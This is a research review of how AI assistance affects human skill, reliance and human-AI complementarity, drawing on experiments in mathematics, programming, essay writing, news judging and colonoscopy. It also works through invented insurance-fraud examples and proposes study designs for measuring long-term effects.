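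Players asked for this feedback more often after wins (21%) than after losses (11%). More skilled players were more willing to examine their losses. In a simple comparison, later accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 0.05 points higher for each loss a player had analysed and 0.05 points lower for each analysed win. This seems to suggest that people learn from feedback on their mistakes.

Riedl and Bogert then tried to remove the effect of motivation. They predicted each player's use of feedback from factors that should affect it without directly affecting how well she plays, such as whether she had used the feature before and how many games other people had analysed that day. They treated the part they could not predict as a sign of motivation and effort. Once they accounted for it, feedback had no detectable average effect on performance, whether it followed a win or a loss.

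The corrected estimate may be biased because motivated players probably discover the feature sooner, so whether someone has used it before may reflect motivation. The evidence that skilled and motivated players use feedback differently is stronger than the evidence that players learn nothing from feedback.

The chess result is compatible with the outage evidence. The support agents' employer provided the AI, and its suggestions appeared while the agents worked. The chess players had to seek feedback after the game, and mostly did so when they had won and had less to correct. An AI could teach people who see good examples throughout the day but do little for those who consult it mainly after they succeed.

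## What happens to people's skill without the AI

The customer-support agents kept some of their gains during AI outages, but people in several experiments did worse without the AI after as little as ten minutes of help. How much this matters depends on whether they lost a skill, never learned it or just stopped trying.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and trying less

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An experienced radiologist who starts to miss tumours when she works without her AI may be an example. A trainee who has read every scan with AI may never acquire the skill in the first place, which Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call "never-skilling". A third person may be as skilled as before but put in less effort because unaided work now seems slow. This person's performance would recover at once if they had a good reason to try,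 whereas the radiologist would need practice and the trainee would need teaching.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that two comparisons can look like deskilling. Suppose the scan reader from the earlier example scores 70 alone. After a month of work with the AI, she scores 80 with it and 72 without it. A colleague who also started at 70 and spent the month working without AI now scores 76. Without the AI, the reader is 4 points behind her colleague but 2 points above her own starting score, so she has learned less than she might have but hasn't lost any skill. Her score also drops 8 points when the AI is taken away, but that gap only measures how much the AI helps her now.

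To show that someone who reads scans with AI has lost skill, researchers would need their unaided scores from before and after they used it, on equally difficult scans. They would also need scores from similar people who worked without AI, because scores can fall for other reasons. Few studies have all of this.

### Why unused skills fade

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI could weaken skill through lack of practice. Skills decline when people stop using them, and skills that depend on thinking decline more than physical routines. The paper cites a study by Casner and colleagues of pilots who had trained to fly by hand but spent most of their careers using autopilot. The pilots' skills at scanning instruments and handling the controls were rusty but largely intact. They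 had become much worse at keeping track of the plane's position, remembering the next steps and recognising instrument failures.

A person who does a task every day with an AI can still stop practising part of it. A radiologist whose AI marks suspicious areas still reads scans, but she may do less of the searching herself. Because her assisted results stay good, she may not notice that her own skill is fading. Similarly, when a task goes smoothly with help, learners can wrongly think they understand it.

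Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to cause more skill decay than autopilot because it takes over more of the judgement. They based this on related research, and in 2024 they knew of no studies that had tested it on AI assistants. Their argument also concerns long periods of disuse. People don't forget a well-practised skill in fifteen minutes, so a drop in performance within one session probably has another cause.

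### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the right answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

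During the first phase of the fraction experiments, people with AI did better than the control group, but they did worse once the AI was removed. The table shows results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
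| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If everyone excluded would have scored zero on the final problems, both groups' true averages would be about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the exclusions could still account for most of the 17-point gap.

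The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared and excluding people based on their results. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI lowered unaided scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people give up, although the reading experiment found both effects.

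Skipping can't explain the whole drop. In each experiment, the gap in correct answers was about twice the gap in skipped problems, so about half of it would remain even if people in the AI group would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Some of the remaining gap may be due to learning that the AI group missed. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves, and anyone who got one wrong saw the correct solution. People who copied the AI's answers got much less practice.

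In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who had not used the AI solved 89%. The control group solved 77%. The people who ignored the AI had much the same experience as the control group, so their 12-point advantage probably reflects who they were. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated, even though the groups did not differ significantly on the three easy fractions. The results therefore do not establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not.

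Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can solve. No one has directly tested either explanation. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to persist, and people might try harder at work.

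A small study suggests that some workers also lower their standards. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study was over or accepted lower-quality writing than usual. One decided that emails to a professor didn't need perfect English. The researchers caution against reading this as skill degradation, because the participants had organised their work around a tool that was suddenly missing. All ten said that using language models had got in the way of developing skills, but the study didn't test their skills.

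### Learning something new with AI

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested AI assistance on high-school students practising mathematics. According to Trattner's summary, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during practice than students with no AI, but worse afterwards when working without it. A version that acted as a tutor and supported students' own work largely prevented this harm. The students were still learning the material, so their lower scores are stronger evidence of reduced learning than of lost skill.

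*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied working programmers. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. They completed two coding tasks, either with an AI assistant or with only documentation and web search, and then took a quiz. The AI group scored around 50%, compared with 65% for the others, according to The Decoder. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

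Everyone was new to Trio, so this is a clear case of people failing to acquire a skill. The quiz tested concepts as well as debugging and code reading, which programmers need to catch an AI's mistakes. Participants who had asked the AI conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the AI group had only about 26 people, so only a handful showed each pattern of use.

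*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning how participants used AI. In the study, 900 Chinese-speaking adults each wrote an essay on a public-policy question. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, then compare the AI's points with their own and write the final text in their own words. A second group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third worked without AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote an essay on another topic without AI. Raters who did not know which group an essay came from scored its reasoning from 1 to 7.

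People who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than people who had never had AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). People who had drafted first scored 0.21 points higher than the group without AI, but that difference was not significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The main result comes from 659 participants. It excludes 69 people from the group without AI because their essays looked AI-written, which is a subjective judgement, but including them hardly changed the result.

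The group that drafted first also compared arguments and rewrote more. Any of these could have prepared them for the next essay, and the experiment can't show which did. The instruction to copy the AI was deliberately extreme, so most people who write with AI probably fall between the two groups. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the drop in skill as immediate and don't claim that it lasts.

In the fraction, programming and essay experiments, researchers found differences within a single session because they tested people without the AI. If they had scored only the fraction problems done with AI, they would have reported that AI improved performance. A one-hour study can therefore measure whether assistance leaves people less able or less willing to do the next task alone, but it can't show whether they would still be behind the next morning.

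### Four weeks of judging news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested people three times over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each shown with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same headlines with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and afterward judged new ones alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

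The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But accuracy on new items judged after the conversation fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, and accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. People who had grown used to the chatbot's fact-checking may have stopped looking for signs of fakery.

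The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. The accuracy of these judgements fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the change was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The interval is too wide to rule out a substantial loss. If the true decline at the start of sessions was smaller than the decline after the conversation, part of the latter was temporary. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependency or fatigue as the cause.

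The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either decline. People may have grown bored with the task. The experiment also used only 49 news items, and a few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could have lowered the scores.

Macnamara and colleagues predicted that people won't notice problems with their skill, and participants' written answers to open-ended questions fit that prediction. Over the month, about 27% of participants became more convinced that the AI had taught them to spot false information, although the group as a whole did not improve.

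### School exams and colonoscopies

Field studies can follow people for longer, but they usually lack random assignment. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. Trattner reports that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, with longer-run losses on entrance exams. The estimates compare students who adopted AI at different times, so they would be wrong if, for example, students tended to adopt it just as they began to struggle.

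Students are still learning, so their lower exam scores don't show that they lost a skill. The best-known evidence of deskilling among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, in the colonoscopies they still did without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

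Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, counts this as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes. Detection rates may have followed an existing trend or varied with the season, or the patients may have been different. In part of the data from a Norwegian study described below, doctors found polyps in 56% of patients who were having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If patients from the second group replaced patients from the first in 15% of a centre's cases, its detection rate would fall by 6 points without any change in the doctors. Researchers can adjust for such shifts statistically, but only if they have recorded the relevant differences between patients.

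Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
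|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a decline almost as large as the Polish one is still possible. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

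The Polish study measured detection while doctors were still using AI for some patients, and the Norwegian study measured it after doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is gone. That would fit a change in attention better than a loss of knowledge. They cite work by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to scanning less might do the same on days without AI, then recover once she knows she can no longer rely on it. Averages over a hundred or so colonoscopies could easily hide a brief dip after the AI's removal.

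Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI much. The AI did not improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. If they kept searching for polyps themselves, they had no reason to lose the skill.

For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and third periods. If they would have improved over that time anyway, a flat detection rate could mean that AI held them back. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about improvement over time in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), which found that detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced it. In that study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster in their colonoscopies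 without AI, while weaker ones showed no significant change.

The field evidence is therefore weak both for and against lasting deskilling. Even a temporary fall in skill would matter, because patients whose doctors use AI only some of the time could get worse care on the days without it. Comparing days with and without AI would then make the AI look more useful than it is.

### When assistance preserves or builds skill

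According to Trattner's review, people in a decision-making task studied by Karny and colleagues (2024) did better with AI, then neither better nor worse once it was gone. In a task about recommending exercises, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found that people did better on their own afterwards if the AI had contrasted its choice with an alternative than if it had only justified its choice. The form of help can therefore affect what people learn. Both groups had AI explanations, so the study didn't test whether people learned more than they would have by practising without AI.

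The mathematics tutor and essay experiments are more informative because both randomly assigned people and included a group without AI. In both, the harm was small or absent when people had to do some of the thinking themselves. The hint-users in the fraction experiment and the programmers who asked conceptual questions fit the same pattern, though they may have been more motivated from the start. None of these results shows that AI users ended up clearly more skilled than people who practised alone. The outage data on support agents come closer to showing a gain from AI, although they compare agents with their earlier performance.

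An AI that makes people think may help them less while they are using it. In the news study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be less accurate during the conversation and more accurate on fake items afterwards. The link with later accuracy is barely significant (p = 0.047), and Rani and colleagues examined up to 21 conversational strategies, so one such result could easily occur by chance.

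The essay experiment found no such trade-off. People who drafted first spent an average of 14.2 minutes on the assisted essay, about a minute longer than those who adopted the AI's text. Raters scored the reasoning in the first group's assisted essays 0.78 points higher, and that group also wrote better unaided essays.

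## How these changes bias an estimate of complementarity

Changes in reliance, checking, learning and unaided skill affect both the team's score and the scores it is compared with, so a single-session estimate of complementarity can be too high or too low.

Complementarity after *t* cases is again the team's accuracy minus the person's or the AI's, whichever is higher:

*C*(*t*) = *T*(*t*) − max{*H*(*t*), *A*(*t*)}

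### Four kinds of case

Suppose every case has two possible answers, such as "fraud" and "no fraud". The person and the AI may both be right, both be wrong, or disagree, in which case exactly one of them is right. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, her reliance matters only when they disagree. The team's accuracy is then

*T* = P(both right) + P(only AI right) × *f* + P(only person right) × (1 − *g*)

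Here *f* is how often she follows the AI when only it is right, and *g* is how often she follows it when only she is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the established measures of relative AI reliance (*f*) and relative self-reliance (1 − *g*), both of which would ideally equal 1.

The AI alone scores P(both right) + P(only AI right). Subtracting this from *T* gives the team's lead over the AI:

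*T* − *A* = P(only person right) × (1 − *g*) − P(only AI right) × (1 − *f*)

The team's lead over the AI is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI minus the share in which she wrongly overrules it. Its lead over the person working alone is the share in which the AI corrects her minus the share in which it leads her to abandon a right answer. Complementarity is the smaller of these two leads, so the team achieves it only if both are positive. This is why Campagner and colleagues tie complementarity to how well each side corrects the other's errors. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the lead over the AI needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

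The formula also limits how much combining human and AI answers can improve accuracy. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would beat the better of the two by the smaller of the two disagreement shares. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured these shares on 3,957 questions that come up when people supervise AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Majority-style votes by three people were right on 12.7% of the questions when the model Claude Sonnet was wrong, and Sonnet was right on 15.5% when the people were wrong. Perfect choices between them would therefore have added 12.7 points to Sonnet's accuracy of 65.3%. Automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers achieved almost none of this gain. Even with the best rule picked for each of 260 setups, they averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

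The disagreement shares can shrink when people see the AI's output. With one form of assistance, the votes' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions that the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the change. The credit-rating studies suggest that months of use might have a similar effect on people's first answers. If so, the ceiling on complementarity will fall even if people's average accuracy improves.

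The formula is less exact when there are more than two options, because the person and the AI can then disagree and both be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a related example, an imagined task with 1,000 possible answers. Two people accept the AI's answer exactly when it is right and otherwise solve the problem themselves. One team scores 82% and the other 55%, because rejecting the AI's wrong answers doesn't help a person who can't find the right ones.

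### One team at three levels of reliance

The following figures are invented for illustration. An insurance worker decides whether claims are fraudulent. She and the AI are both right on 62% of claims, only the AI is right on 18%, only she is right on 13%, and both are wrong on 7%. The AI's accuracy on its own is therefore 80%, and hers is 75%. The table shows what happens if her skill stays the same but her reliance on the AI changes.

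| Pattern of reliance | Follows AI when only it is right | Follows AI when only she is right | Team accuracy | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 20% | 77.8% | −2.2 points |
| Selective | 75% | 25% | 85.3% | +5.3 points |
| Near-total | 95% | 90% | 80.4% | +0.4 points |

When she is cautious, she corrects the AI on 10.4% of claims but wrongly overrules it on 12.6%, so the team does worse than the AI. When she is selective, she corrects it on almost as many claims (9.8%) but wrongly overrules it on only 4.5%, so the team does better than the AI. When she relies on the AI almost completely, she rarely does either, and the team scores about the same as the AI.

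Across the three rows, the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI rises from 26% to 54% to 93%. Complementarity rises and then falls, so a researcher who knew only that her reliance increased could not tell whether the team improved. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, the team could be right on every case or on only a third, depending on which advice people reject.

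*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying too much or too little on AI from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. It does this by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker at the same level of reliance. The paper's ideal decision-maker makes the best use of the available information, but this example uses a simpler version with perfect knowledge. If the insurance worker always knew who was right, she would score 93%. With selective reliance she scores 7.8 points lower, and only 1.3 of those points come from how often she follows the AI. With near-total reliance she scores 12.6 points lower, and 10.8 of those points come from following it too often. At near-total reliance, better explanations of the AI's advice would therefore help her little unless she also followed it less.

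### What clinicians did in seven experiments

The cautious pattern resembles how clinicians behaved in several real experiments. Campagner and colleagues report counts for seven diagnostic tasks in which clinicians answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Task | Followed AI when only it was right | Followed AI when only the clinician was right | Complementarity |
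|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 16% | 9% | −3.0 points |
| Heart recordings | 41% | 14% | −3.6 points |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% | +9.4 points |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 37% | 15% | −5.6 points |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 34% | 15% | −0.5 points |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 34% | 22% | +1.6 points |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 36% | +3.4 points |

In the four tasks without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians kept their own answer in 85% to 91% of the cases where only they were right, but they lost ground by also rejecting the AI's answer in 59% to 84% of the cases where only it was right. These counts suggest that the clinicians overruled the AI too often. They fit less well with the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

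The data also violate the assumption that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it. In the colitis task, more than half of the gain came from clinicians who changed a wrong answer that the AI had also given. Perhaps being asked a second time prompted them to look again, which would be a benefit of the procedure more than of the AI's advice.

### A growing lead over a weaker person

Suppose that after a year of near-total reliance, the insurance worker's unaided accuracy falls from 75% to 67%. In this continuation of the invented example, she and the AI are both right on 57% of claims, only the AI is right on 23%, only she is right on 10%, and both are wrong on 10%. If she still follows the AI in 95% and 90% of the two kinds of disagreement, the team scores

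0.57 + 0.23 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 79.9%

The 8-point drop in the person's skill has lowered the team's score by only half a point, because she was hardly using it. With selective reliance, the same drop would have lowered the score by 3.5 points, from 85.3% to 81.8%. A team's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a person's skill when she accepts almost everything the AI suggests.

The team's lead over her unaided score is even more misleading. In her first session, when she was cautious, the team scored 2.8 points more than she did alone. A year later the lead has grown to 12.9 points, but only 2 points of the increase come from a higher team score. The rest comes from a drop in her unaided score, so the increase makes her use of the AI seem to have improved more than it has.

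Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, describes this problem with an accounting identity:

change in the team's lead = change in the team's performance − change in the benchmark

If the benchmark, the score the team is compared with, falls faster than the team's score, the team's lead grows even though the team is getting worse. In Heydari's example, the team's score falls from 90 to 85 and the person's unaided score falls from 80 to 70, while the AI alone scores 75 throughout. The team's lead over the person therefore grows from 10 points to 15. Complementarity, the team's lead over the better of the person and the AI alone, stays at 10 points because the better score falls from 80 to 75, as much as the team's.

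A fixed AI limits the distortion because the benchmark can't fall below the AI's score, but some distortion remains. The team in this example lost 5 points, yet its complementarity didn't change. If the AI had scored 60, complementarity would have risen from 10 to 15. Researchers therefore need to report the human, AI and team scores as well as the difference.

Complementarity can fall even as a team improves, if the benchmark rises faster than the team's accuracy. Suppose the insurance worker relies on the AI selectively and practice raises her unaided accuracy to 88%. If she and the AI are both right on 72% of claims, only the AI is right on 8% and only she is right on 16%, the team scores 90%. The team's accuracy has risen by almost 5 points, but complementarity has fallen from 5.3 points to 2. Something similar may have happened to Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, whose assistance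 stopped helping after their unaided accuracy rose.

Unaided accuracy can also stay the same while a person becomes more or less useful to the team. Heydari models a person who learns to solve some of 25 types of problem, 20 of which the AI always solves and five of which it never does. She learns to solve 17 types whether she works mostly from the AI's answers or independently, but these include only one of the five in the first case and an average of 2.7 in the second. Her unaided accuracy is 68% either way, yet the most she could add to the AI's 80% is 4 points in the first case and almost 11 in the second. These figures come from a model, not from data on people, but a test of unaided skill could miss the same difference in practice.

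### Which baseline to use

The insurance worker's team scores 79.9% after a year, but its lead depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | Their accuracy | Team's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Her own unaided work now | 67% | 12.9 points |
| Similar workers who never used the AI and did not change | 75% | 4.9 points |
| Similar workers who never used the AI and improved with practice | 78% | 1.9 points |
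| The AI alone | 80% | Just below zero |

Comparing her assisted score with her current unaided score shows how much the company would lose if the AI failed tomorrow. Comparing it with the scores of workers who never used the AI shows what adopting it has achieved. Comparing it with the AI's own score shows whether keeping a person in the process improves accuracy. A researcher can go wrong by measuring one of these and drawing a conclusion about another. The Polish colonoscopy results could be misread this way if AI caused the doctors' unaided detection rates to fall.

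In the four-week news study by Rani and colleagues, unaided accuracy at the start of sessions fell by 6.8 points, though the fall may have been due to chance. If accuracy after the discussion with the chatbot had stayed the same, this fall would have increased the chatbot's apparent benefit by the same amount.

Heydari distinguishes three comparisons, including strong complementarity and architectural advantage. Strong complementarity compares the team with the better of the person and the AI at the same moment, as *C*(*t*) does. Architectural advantage compares one way of organising the work with another. In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, for instance, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancer. This cut their reading workload by 44.3% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists without AI, with a similar cancer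 detection rate. A hospital could reasonably adopt the new system on this evidence, but establishing complementarity would also require results for the AI alone and for radiologists working alone under comparable conditions.

The last comparison, trajectory policy advantage, looks at total performance over time. Each policy starts from the same point and produces its own history of learning or skill loss. Suppose the insurance company could have its worker use the AI on every claim, or keep a fifth of claims for unaided practice. With selective reliance, using the AI on every claim scores 85.3% this month, while keeping a fifth aside scores 0.8 × 85.3 + 0.2 × 75, or 83.2%. But if constant use eventually leads to near-total reliance and lost skill, the score for using the AI on every claim falls to 79.9%. If regular practice prevents both, keeping a fifth aside gives the higher total in the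 long run. These numbers are again invented, and whether a fifth would be enough would have to be tested.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) splits the total effect in trials that compare people with and without an algorithm's advice into two parts. The immediate effect is how much people gain or lose when they first get the advice. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the advice all along and people who are only now getting it. These add up to the global effect, the difference between always having the advice and never having it. The paper also defines a skilling effect, the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it.

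If someone new to the AI would still gain 2.8 points after a year, the insurance worker's immediate effect is 2.8, her habituation effect is 2.1 and her global effect is 4.9. Her skilling effect is −8. A single-session study can estimate only the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 publications reporting randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour from repeated use.

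The global effect measures augmentation, so it can be positive even when the team does worse than the AI alone. Estimating it requires a control group that has never used the AI. If researchers instead show the advice on a random half of each person's cases, the advice may already have changed the habits and skill that person brings to the unaided cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the broader point that an experiment's design can itself change how decision-makers behave, and so change the estimated effect.

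### When a one-session estimate is wrong

Heydari's identity implies that a one-session estimate of complementarity is too low if the team later improves by more than the better of the person and the AI does, and too high if the team improves by less or declines by more. The insurance example can produce either error, whether or not complementarity changes sign.

| Reliance in the first session | Later behaviour | Estimate | Later value | Error |
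|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Selective | −2.2 | +5.3 | Too low, wrong sign |
| Cautious | Near-total, with less skill | −2.2 | Just below zero | Too low, right sign |
| Selective | Near-total | +5.3 | +0.4 | Too high, right sign |
| Selective | Near-total, with less skill | +5.3 | Just below zero | Too high, wrong sign |

Even a single kind of change can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose familiarity makes a person follow the AI more often in every kind of disagreement, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. If both *f* and *g* rise by an amount *x*, the team's accuracy changes by

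*x* × (*A* − *H*)

because the difference between the two disagreement shares equals the difference between the AI's accuracy and the person's. Growing reliance of this kind therefore helps a team whose AI is better than the person and hurts one whose AI is worse.

The endoscopy tasks show that the bias can go in either direction. For risk of bleeding, the AI was right 83.5% of the time and clinicians 73.0%, so if clinicians followed the AI in 10 percentage points more of their disagreements with it, the team's accuracy would rise by about 1 point. For colitis, the AI was right 80.0% of the time and clinicians 82.6%, so the same change would lower accuracy by about 0.3 points. If these clinicians came to trust the AI more over time, a one-session estimate would be too low for bleeding and too high for colitis.

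Adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the average shortfall in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, because that average combines people who overruled good advice with people who accepted bad advice. Suppose half of a study's participants start with the cautious pattern and half with near-total reliance. Their average complementarity in the first session is −0.9 points. It rises to +5.3 if they all learn to be selective, but only to +0.4 if they all drift towards near-total reliance.

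A better AI doesn't guarantee a better team in the long run. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) examines when a more capable AI makes people less productive. It models users who choose what is best for them now and ignore the effect on their skill, and considers their productivity once skill has reached a steady state. Greater reliance alone could have a similar effect. If an upgrade raised the insurance AI's accuracy from 80% to 82% but moved its user from selective to near-total reliance, the team's accuracy would fall from 85.3% to about 82%.

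Long-run results may also depend on small differences at the start. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people's reliance follows recent performance, while their skill grows with practice and declines when they delegate. Two workers might score 79% and 81% next to an AI that scores 80%. The first would hand most of her work to the AI because it does slightly better, so she would get less practice and fall further behind. The second would keep doing the work and pull ahead. In a session of 30 cases, chance typically moves a score of around 80% by about 7 points, so a researcher would be unlikely to tell the two workers apart.

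## Study designs that measure settled behaviour

To measure settled behaviour, researchers have to follow people for weeks or months and work out which changes came from using the AI. Comparing their scores at the start and the end isn't enough. If the insurance worker's team score rises from 77.8% to 79.9% in a year, she may have learned to use the AI better, but she may also have had easier claims or a better version of the AI.

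### Four groups after *k* weeks

Researchers can rule out these explanations by adding comparison groups. Suppose one group of workers judges claims with the AI for *k* weeks, while another does the same job without it until the day of the test. That day, both groups judge the same claims with the same version of the AI. If their judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the weeks of earlier use.

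To measure unaided skill, two more groups take the test without the AI. One has used it for *k* weeks and the other has never had it. With the insurance figures from the last section and a *k* of 52, the four scores are:

| | Tested with the AI | Tested without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for a year | 79.9% | 67% |
| Never used it before the test | 77.8% | 75% |

Researchers have to assign at random who uses the AI for the year and, again at random on the test day, who has it for the test. If workers chose for themselves, the two rows might differ because keener or weaker workers had picked the AI.

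| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced users with the AI, newcomers with it | +2.1 points | Effect of past use on work with the AI |
| Experienced users without the AI, people who never had it | −8 points | Effect of past use on unaided skill |
| Newcomers with the AI, people who never had it | +2.8 points | Help the AI gives a first-time user |
| Experienced users with the AI, experienced users without it | +12.9 points | Help the AI gives an experienced user |

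The 2.1-point effect on work with the AI is the closest measure of learned use, but it also includes some of the skill loss. In the example, the change in reliance alone would have added 2.6 points, and the loss of skill subtracted 0.5. To estimate complementarity, researchers also need the AI's score on the test claims when it works alone, which is 80% here.

Trattner proposes a similar experiment for fact-checking and calls the difference between experienced users with and without the AI the "tool-removal cost". Despite its name, this difference doesn't measure skill loss, because that requires a comparison with the group that never had the AI.

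The result depends partly on what that group does during the *k* weeks. If its members judge claims every day and improve from 75% to 78%, the experienced users will be 11 points behind. Eight of those points are skill the experienced users lost, and three are learning they missed. A test at the start of the year would separate the two. Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the task without AI and one that spends the same time on something unrelated. He also recommends testing people on new cases after a delay, so that researchers don't mistake a brief after-effect for a lasting change.

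An AI that remembers its users may, after a year, give an experienced user better answers than it gives a newcomer. To separate this effect from changes in the users, researchers could give some experienced users a fresh account on the test day. Any advantage they still have over newcomers must come from the users themselves.

### The same comparison in online experiments

Internet companies have measured this kind of learning for years. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied whether people become more or less willing to click on search ads. One group of users saw a changed version of the search page for months. Each day, the researchers also showed the changed page, for that day only, to a new random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the old version. The two groups saw the same page, so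 any difference in their clicking came from what they had seen before.

This corresponds to comparing experienced users with newcomers while both have the AI. Hohnhold and colleagues also used a "post-period", in which they showed the same version to people who had seen the changed page and people who had not. In a study of AI assistance, giving neither group the AI afterwards would measure the change in unaided skill. However, a post-period gives no results until the treatment ends.

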